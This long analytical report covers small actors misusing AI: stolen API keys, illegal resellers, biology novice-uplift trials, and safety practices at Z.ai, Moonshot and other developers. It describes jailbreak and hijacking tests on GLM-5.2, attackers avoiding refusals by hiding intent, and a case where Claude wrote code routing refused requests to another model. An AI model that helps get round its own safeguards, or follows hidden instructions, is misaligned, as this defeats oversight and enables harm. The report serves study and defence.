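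Greig quotes Amazon's conclusion that one operation used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reported that decoy machines had received requests from the attackers' Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests contained the agents' working memory, so Amazon could read the agents' own records of the campaigns. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre*, describes the agents as having unknowingly revealed their attacks to Amazon.

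Such an operation can keep going if each stolen key is worth more than it costs to find:

value of AI use per key > cost of one search / chance that a search finds a working key

If a search costs $0.10 and one in a thousand finds a working key, each key costs $100 to find. Thieves triple their money if they can run up $300 of AI use before someone cancels the key, but lose money if spending limits and faster detection hold them to $50.

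Cheaper AI makes such an operation harder to stop. If prices fall tenfold, the same key costs $10 to find, and the operation becomes profitable despite the $50 limit. The owner and the supplier would have to cut the thieves off five times sooner or make keys much harder to find.

Many stolen logins are already in circulation. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed one collection of stolen data, released in August 2026, from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data included dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which let a thief use an account without logging in. Some tokens were for large technology companies rather than AI services, so fewer gave access to a powerful model. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells login security, but a few working keys are enough for an attack.

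Illegal resellers sell access to models through stolen and fraudulent accounts. A buyer in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can pay a reseller to pass requests through accounts that appear to be elsewhere. This makes the reseller's customers hard to tell apart. Anthropic found one such account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The proposal concerned weakening a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it.

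A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access but sent customers' requests to another model and stole their real Claude logins. Such fraud makes resold access riskier for attackers too, but does not seem to have deterred them.

An attacker with a stolen API key saves no money by using an open-weight model instead, but does gain privacy. The provider can screen requests made with the key, and the key's owner may notice the bill, while nobody checks a model running on the attacker's own machine.

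Outsiders can gain access to a privately run model. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes criminals who searched for poorly protected AI systems, mostly self-hosted ones, and resold access to them. An attacker can therefore use an open-weight model without buying the hardware or dealing with a legitimate hosting company. Only the machine's owner is in a position to notice, and the owner is often a firm with no reason to look for misuse.

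### Attackers who use several suppliers

When an attacker uses models from several suppliers, each supplier also sees only part of the attack. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Amazon studied an unskilled attacker who used one AI tool to plan attacks and write code, and another to move through networks after breaking in. The attacker struggled whenever a plan met resistance, which suggests that two assistants did not make up for a lack of skill.

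Some users deliberately divide work between models. The developer of the biology platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the bans, the developer extended the system and checked that forbidden requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the task as a way to avoid excessive refusals. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists who used the platform of intending harm, but an attacker could copy the arrangement.

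Users can also combine a hosted model with a private one. A China-based military researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, then connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts, but it could not recall the finished software or see what the private model did with it.

The obvious response is for suppliers to share warnings, and Anthropic has passed findings to other AI companies in several cases. This works only if each company can recognise the same user under a different name. Attackers also have a reason to move to suppliers that do not take part. Sharing warnings does not cover privately run models, because no supplier can see how they are used.

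In some cases, a large developer has received requests from people who didn't know they were using its model. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It makes a similar accusation against DeepSeek. The forwarded requests included surveillance data from a user who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military.

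These are a competitor's accusations. If they are correct, a user who chooses a Chinese service to avoid an American company's monitoring may not escape it. Investigators would also have to be careful about attributing work done through a Chinese developer's service to that developer's model, because Claude might have done some of it.

### Strict filters and legitimate users

Stronger filters can reduce misuse on one service and push people towards another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the model's safeguards interfered, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A bird flu researcher stayed with Anthropic but used its weakest models, because the stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that, as a result, Claude mostly helped with clerical tasks.

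The bird flu case is the better outcome for oversight because the researcher got less help and remained where the supplier could investigate. If an open-weight model had offered expert help without restrictions, the researcher might have switched to it because of the same filter, and Anthropic could no longer have influenced or seen what the researcher did.

Legitimate defenders face the same incentive. A company testing its own security uses many of the same steps as an intruder, so a filter that stops attackers can also stop the company's staff. A hospital's security team that keeps getting refusals could download an open-weight model and finish the test. Nobody is worse off if that model is good enough, but if it is weaker than the closed one, the filter reduces the advantage that defenders should get from having the best models first.

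Vetted access is meant to solve this problem by letting known defenders through. It suits large security companies, which can easily prove who they are. An independent researcher or a small hospital may find this harder, and may have to choose between a restricted model and an open one. Filters are therefore most useful when approval is quick and cheap and open alternatives remain clearly weaker. The gap between open and restricted models was narrowing by the end of 2026, after Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on several simulated networks.

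### Open-weight models inside American companies

Most organisations that use open-weight models are ordinary businesses, and often no outsider knows which models they run. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated the use of Chinese models in the United States. Their 2026 report found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. The committees drew on classified briefings and outside research, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool.

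A firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the firms that buy the product may not know where the model came from. The committees compare this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. A model is harder to trace than network equipment because anyone can copy it.

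The committees are mainly concerned about dependence on China, which is a separate problem from misuse. Firms adopt Chinese models because they save money. Widespread business use, such as a food delivery company using a Chinese model to answer customers, does not show that small attackers have gained anything.

Untracked use makes some misuse harder to deal with. If researchers find a hidden flaw in a model, nobody can warn all the firms that run it. If criminals hijack a company's model for attacks, the company may not know that it has one. An incumbent that finds a similar problem in its own service can fix it for everyone and contact the affected customers. The committees recommend a set of measures under the heading "Know What Is Running", but even a complete list of business users would leave out people who download a model to cause harm.

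## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

Biology is the usual example of how someone with a downloaded model could cause mass casualties. An infectious disease spreads by itself, so the harm need not depend on the attacker's money or number of helpers. In the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, by contrast, attackers had to break into more organisations to do more harm. Even a small chance of a successful biological attack matters because it could do so much harm.

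Cheap models raise the risk of a catastrophic attack by a small actor less in biology than in hacking. An agent can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, and if it fails, another run may cost only a few dollars. A biological weapon requires materials, equipment, a place to work and people with practical lab skills. Living organisms behave unpredictably, one attempt can take weeks, and someone could notice any purchase or accident. If advice accounts for 2% of a project's cost, getting it free saves only that 2%. Cheap advice matters much more if it replaces an expert the attacker could never have recruited.

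Researchers test how much AI models help novices in biology by giving some novices the models, limiting others to the ordinary internet, and comparing the results. They call the difference uplift.

### Large gains on written tasks

Uplift is large when the work is answering questions or solving problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, worked on longer computing problems, each under only one of these conditions.

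Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. Most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the written results come from only ten people and a few participants found some of the questions online.

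The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gain when it asked non-experts to write a plan for a laboratory procedure. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, 54% would succeed with a model. The institute tested some of the plans in a laboratory to check its scoring.

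### A small or uncertain gain in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effect on biology, ran the largest trial of whether novices can turn such advice into practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

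Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. Other results showed some signs of a benefit. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on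 21 of them.

The trial was too small to be conclusive because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The designers therefore combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. That estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The table compares the laboratory results with the written ones.

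| What the study measured | Study | Result with models, relative to internet only | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on written and computer tasks | Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Odds of writing a feasible plan | UK AI Security Institute | 4.7 times | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Success on a typical laboratory task (combined estimate) | Hong and colleagues | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
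| Success on all three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The ranges for the laboratory results include both no effect and a gain large enough to matter. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

### Why the two results can both be true

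A wrong answer on a test costs one mark, while a wrong decision in a laboratory can ruin weeks of work. If a procedure needs k separate decisions, and advice on each is right with probability a, the chance that all the advice is right is

chance of a fully correct procedure = a<sup>k</sup>

If a model raised a novice's accuracy on each decision from 20% to 80%, the novice would still have only an 11% chance of making ten correct decisions in a row. Real novices can notice some mistakes and try again, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows why a good test score is not enough. A small further gain on a test could also have a large effect, since raising accuracy from 90% to 99% would increase the chance of getting all ten decisions right from 35% to 90%.

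A novice in a laboratory also has to work out what to ask, whereas a test supplies the question. Zhang and colleagues found that even on written tasks, models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and those who used the models most did no better on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows how to do something with your hands.

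Bad advice was a further cause of failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's records for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the research institute RAND. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the group with models had chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped most of the others.

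Laboratory notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, 27 people had used the wrong materials and four more had used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the practical part, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied. The true rate for an average novice may be lower, since people who chose the right materials and method may also have been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis suggests that lack of manual skill protects against misuse less than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

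*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that tacit knowledge, or skill that people find hard to put into words, covers two very different things. A beginner can learn routine techniques in weeks, while an expert's judgment about unfamiliar failures takes years to develop. The paper argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine techniques. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices without models learned to keep cells alive. The trial also allowed only 156 hours of work, or about four full-time weeks, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

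A real attacker would have more time, but the trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways. Participants had a working laboratory and all their materials, they did not have to hide their work, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and separated them from each other.

### Whether newer models would do better

The models in these studies are more than a year older than the best available at the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the laboratory trial with current models. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors explains that companies often replace their models before researchers doing an in-depth study can recruit participants, run the experiment and analyse the results.

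Tests of current models without human novices suggest that practical judgment is still a weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The score may be somewhat too harsh, because experiments other than those the scientists chose could also have been sensible.

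Professional scientists have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with a strong record. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, respondents expected slow progress, predicting 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since success could rise faster if wrong advice caused many of the failures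 and newer models give better advice.

People with training may gain more than novices. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Evaluators did not consider even the best plans fully viable. There seem to be no published trials of how much models help such people with laboratory work. This is a serious gap because trained people already have most of the skills and need much less help to become dangerous.

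### Open-weight models

Because attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a fair test has to measure what the model can do after someone has modified it. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing could make the model. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, then to do as well as possible on biology.

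OpenAI used a threshold called "High", which a model crosses if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified model scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the company's biology tests, and o3 was itself below the threshold. In separate tests by SecureBio, the two models performed about equally well. The modified model usually did slightly better than the open-weight models then available from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing it might slightly extend what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers agreed that the modified model had not reached High.

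The method was sound in one important respect, since it tested the model an attacker could build as well as the one OpenAI released. It probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the conclusion was about models that are now old. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to o3, and by the end of the same summer anyone could download a model of about that standard, so the trial's uncertain result probably applies to the open-weight models of 2025 as well.

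Much less is known about the open-weight models of 2026, and CAISI did not check the accuracy of GLM-5.2's answers to biology questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an American open-weight model from November, with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and others, and rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". This rating covers marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds to that from existing models, so it could be true even if all these models were far more helpful than gpt-oss. A trial that gave novices one of these models with its safeguards removed would be much more informative.

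### From cheap advice to mass harm

Advice from cheap AI models makes mass harm by small groups more likely only if the advice is good and attackers can use it to succeed in the laboratory, get the materials unnoticed and produce something that harms many people. Some people must also want to do this and choose biology over simpler weapons.

The evidence is strongest that novices can get advice. Models give them expert-level answers to many written questions, and strong open-weight models are available to download. The evidence that novices can use this advice in a laboratory is mixed, and the trials did not test whether they could obtain materials. The trials also did not test whether novices could produce a dangerous agent in quantity and spread it, which no ethical experiment could test. A group could complete every task in the Active Site trial and still be far from having a weapon.

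A survey by Parry and colleagues gives an idea of how much the untested steps matter. They asked respondents for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. A fivefold gain in laboratory success slightly more than doubled the median estimate of the risk. The increase may have been smaller because respondents expected other obstacles to remain, and because accidents in professional laboratories do not depend on novices. These estimates are opinions, and they varied widely. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more.

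Terrorists have so far used AI mostly for propaganda, translation and transcription, but some have also used it to plan attacks. A man who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 had talked to a chatbot about killing the Queen. By July 2026, one counter-terrorism group had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases average only two or three deaths each, and AI's involvement does not show that the attacks would have failed without it.

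Al-Qaeda spent considerable resources on chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without demonstrating a serious ability to use them. Biological weapons are also less reliable than terrorists usually want. CSIS expects terrorist groups to rely on commercial and open-source models rather than develop their own, so they are likely to benefit from whatever developers release. Better models could make biological weapons look more attractive, including to people who overestimate how much a model can help them. Some of those people would fail, and might get caught buying supplies, but the number of attempts would still go up.

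### Rare events and controls on materials

Small trials and a reassuring history can't rule out a rare catastrophe. If one novice in 1,000 could succeed at something dangerous with a model's help, a trial with 77 such novices would have a 93% chance of recording no successes. If 1,000 people with the same ability tried, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The average result also matters less than the best one, because one capable person or group is enough to cause a catastrophe.

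This calculation is a good reason not to treat the Active Site trial as proof of safety. It does not show that the danger is high, because it can be done with any small assumed probability. Probably far fewer than 1,000 people would make a serious attempt, and each would face obstacles that the trial removed.

Suppliers can strengthen some of those obstacles. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Suppliers of other sensitive materials and equipment can check their customers too. These checks apply whichever model an attacker uses, because even users of open-weight models need physical materials. If better models doubled the number of competent attempts and checks on materials stopped 90% of them, the number that got through would be a fifth of what it was before.

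Gaps in coverage weaken supplier checks, because an attacker can look for a supplier that does not make them. The checks also do less against someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory, and a capable model might help a buyer appear legitimate. It is hard to judge from the Active Site trial how much protection the checks add, because the researchers supplied all the materials.

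## Safety practices at Z.ai, Moonshot and other newer developers

Some protections against misuse, such as checks on laboratory supplies, work whichever model an attacker uses, but many depend on the model's developer, who decides what the model learns, which requests it refuses and whether to publish its weights. Newer developers now make these decisions for models only a few months behind the strongest ones. They have adopted some of the established developers' safety practices, especially those that protect paying customers. They have been much slower to test for harm to everyone else, or at least to publish the results.

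The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results at or before launch, when the results could still affect a decision to release or adopt the model. The 3.6% figure may make the developers look worse than they are, since many of the models were probably too weak to be dangerous. Developers may also have run tests that they kept private, but outsiders cannot check those.

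### Z.ai

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published scores for coding and other general skills. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported nothing on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, and CAISI ran its own tests of all three.

To test the safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

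CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and recorded when a model first refused or its safeguards stepped in. GLM-5.2 never refused. It probably responded differently to the 30 requests because they stated a harmful purpose, while the exploit tasks looked like ordinary security research. Attackers can avoid a safeguard that reacts to stated intent by not stating theirs, but a stricter safeguard would also block honest security testers.

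GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the US models, and in more detail. CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, with the developers' separate classifiers switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its service. The gap therefore reflects the missing classifiers as well as differences in training. CAISI's set-up was a realistic test of what someone with a downloaded copy could do, and if anything understated it, because it left the model's refusals in place.

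GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI then generated new attacks with an automated system. GLM-5.2 resisted more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the US closed models did.

These mixed results make sense if customers' interests drive safety work. A hijacked agent harms the customer who runs it, so resistance to hijacking helps sell a model. Developers have less commercial reason to stop a model from helping attackers write exploits, because the victims had no say in which model the attacker used.

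The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the broadest comparison of developers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They gave Z.ai a D-, down from a D the previous winter. They found it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful procedures for handling incidents. But Z.ai had not published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

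That finding seems to conflict with the risk management framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai in 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it may have missed the framework, or the reviewers may not have counted general guidance as a commitment by Z.ai. Helping to write good guidance is promising, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without results that would show whether it follows such guidance.

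### Moonshot

Moonshot releases its models first on its own service and then as weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking. Moonshot still published the weights, and the delay between the two releases did not lead to working safeguards. It may have considered this acceptable because the institutes also found K3 well behind the best closed models.

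Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking. AsiaOne reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's internal test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

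| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still far better than K3 at exploiting flaws, probably because much of hacking is programming, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to improve.

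How much filtering helps depends on which tasks the filtered model fails. If its failures are random, an attacker needs only about 12% more attempts for each success. If it fails mostly on the hardest flaws, filtering may have removed the skills that matter most. The overall percentages do not show which is the case.

Filtering moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, but that aim sets a weak limit, because if every developer may match the strongest model already available, one careless release raises the limit for all of them.

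Moonshot does not seem to have strengthened refusals to match the filtering. Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro refused no tasks in AISI's December tests of simulated attacks. AISI used the model through Moonshot's service, where the company could have added a classifier, so open weights cannot explain the lack of refusals.

Moonshot may have made the cuts out of concern about misuse, to avoid trouble with the Chinese and US governments, or both. It announced them about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, and a few months after the White House accused the company of using banned chips. If official pressure was the main reason, other Chinese developers are more likely to make similar cuts.

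The terms of Kimi K3's licence are mainly commercial. According to TechInformed, larger companies that offer the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must display its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use. Moonshot could use its agreements with hosting companies to require checks for misuse, which would cover people who use the model through those companies but not people who run it themselves.

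### DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon

DeepSeek's practices matter because attackers using Artex favoured its models. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F, down from a D, and found no published safety framework. It also gave the company an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. These findings are consistent with the FBI's remark that DeepSeek's models had no observable guardrails against use with Artex, although the FBI was describing the models' behaviour in attacks and the institute was judging the company's disclosures.

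Mistral, a French company, came last of the nine and failed in five of the six areas that the index covers. The reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, and that its models did poorly on safety benchmarks. A year earlier, in 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a framework for screening users' inputs but no tests of dangerous capabilities. They also cited reports that it had committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

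Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon has far more money than any of the newer developers and can afford whatever tests it wants, but it has no more control than they do over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The July index did not grade Amazon, so it does not show whether the company uses its wealth to make its releases safer. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, for which it ran worst-case tests in biology, is a better-documented case of a rich firm publishing weights.

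### How safety practices spread

Public promises are the most visible way for safety practices to spread, but they have a poor record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks.

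In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. These included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. SemiAnalysis's count shows that outsiders can rarely check whether the companies kept this promise. It does not show that they broke it, because they could have tested their models without publishing the results.

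Companies can also copy safety frameworks from each other. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated their frameworks. The institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so they may have been responding to the law more than imitating each other. It also found that some of the frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. A newer developer that copied one of these could have a framework that looks respectable but doesn't require it to delay anything.

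Pressure from customers may work better, as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests. A bank that wants an agent to handle its email has good reason to ask whether a stranger could take control of the agent, but little reason to ask whether the model helps amateurs with biology, unless the bank worries about its reputation or a regulator.

Shared tests could give customers a reason to care about safety by making differences between developers easy to see. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests of refusals with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common attempts to bypass them. Models also have to answer harmless requests, so they can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. A separate tracker compares how models behave as agents, and Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*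 (2026) reports that open-weight models did worst. The index and the tracker both launched around the beginning of December 2026, so it is too early to say whether they will change what developers do.

Shared tests could also mislead. A developer can train a model to refuse the kinds of request in a test without making it safer elsewhere, and two tests of the same model can give very different results. GLM-5.2 would seem well protected against misuse for hacking to a buyer who saw only its answers to the 30 malicious requests, but it would seem unprotected to one who saw only the exploit tasks.

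Developers can directly borrow the technique of filtering training data. OpenAI filtered dangerous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, according to its model card, more than a year before Moonshot did the same for hacking. Moonshot may not have got the idea from OpenAI, but its work shows that a newer developer can carry out a demanding safety measure and still produce a competitive model.

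### How they weaken

Cost is not a convincing reason for publishing nothing, though it is a common explanation for weak safety practices. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and the $600,000 safety team imagined earlier would cost about 0.6% of that. CAISI's refusal tests used 30 hacking requests and ten exploit tasks, a much smaller job than training the model, which Z.ai had already paid for. Z.ai's market value was about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could probably have raised more money.

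Cost better explains the lack of more ambitious work. Laboratory trials with novices take months of staff time, and a test like OpenAI's requires a lot of extra model training. Governments or groups of developers could share these costs, as CAISI and AISI in effect already do when they test open-weight models at public expense.

Rapid releases make even good tests less useful. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out, and published it on 17 July. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so outsiders had a current assessment of its best model for only a few weeks, and they got it after the weights were already available for anyone to download. A developer that released models more slowly would give testers more time but would risk losing customers to a rival with a newer model.

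Rivalry has also weakened safety commitments at the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Newer developers that look to the market leaders for a standard will find a lower one than a year or two earlier.

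Publishing weights can also reduce a developer's motive to build safeguards. If users can remove refusals soon after release, spending money on them provides little protection, and a developer may reasonably spend it elsewhere. The developer may then neglect its own hosted service, where refusals and classifiers would still work. K3.1 Pro's complete lack of refusals through Moonshot's service is consistent with this, although AISI's results do not show the reason.

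### Whether size explains the difference

The July ratings give only limited support to the view that large firms are careful and small ones are not. The table shows each company's overall score, which runs from 0 to 4.3, its results in the two areas most relevant to misuse, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

| Company | Country of owner | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Survey |
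|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

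The three incumbents scored highest, as expected if larger companies have better safety practices, but size doesn't explain the other companies' scores well. Z.ai scored about the same as Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, and higher than xAI, which has far more money. Anthropic also scored higher than Google, which is much bigger. Money may be necessary for the best safety work, but several well-funded companies still do poorly.

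Country explains little more, since most of the gap between the US companies' average of 1.78 and the Chinese companies' 0.74 comes from the three incumbents. Without them, the two remaining US companies average 0.99. The three failing companies are from the United States, China and France.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of protection against misuse because they also give credit for things that have little to do with it, such as endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also have earned them credit for work that other companies do but don't disclose. Small differences in the ratings, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, are not meaningful.

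The choice between closed and open weights matters a great deal after release but does not determine what a developer does beforehand. OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta published no assessment against its own safety framework when it released the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025. Both companies were rich and published their models' weights, so neither wealth nor release method can explain the difference. The priorities of a company's leaders and the demands of customers and governments probably explain more.

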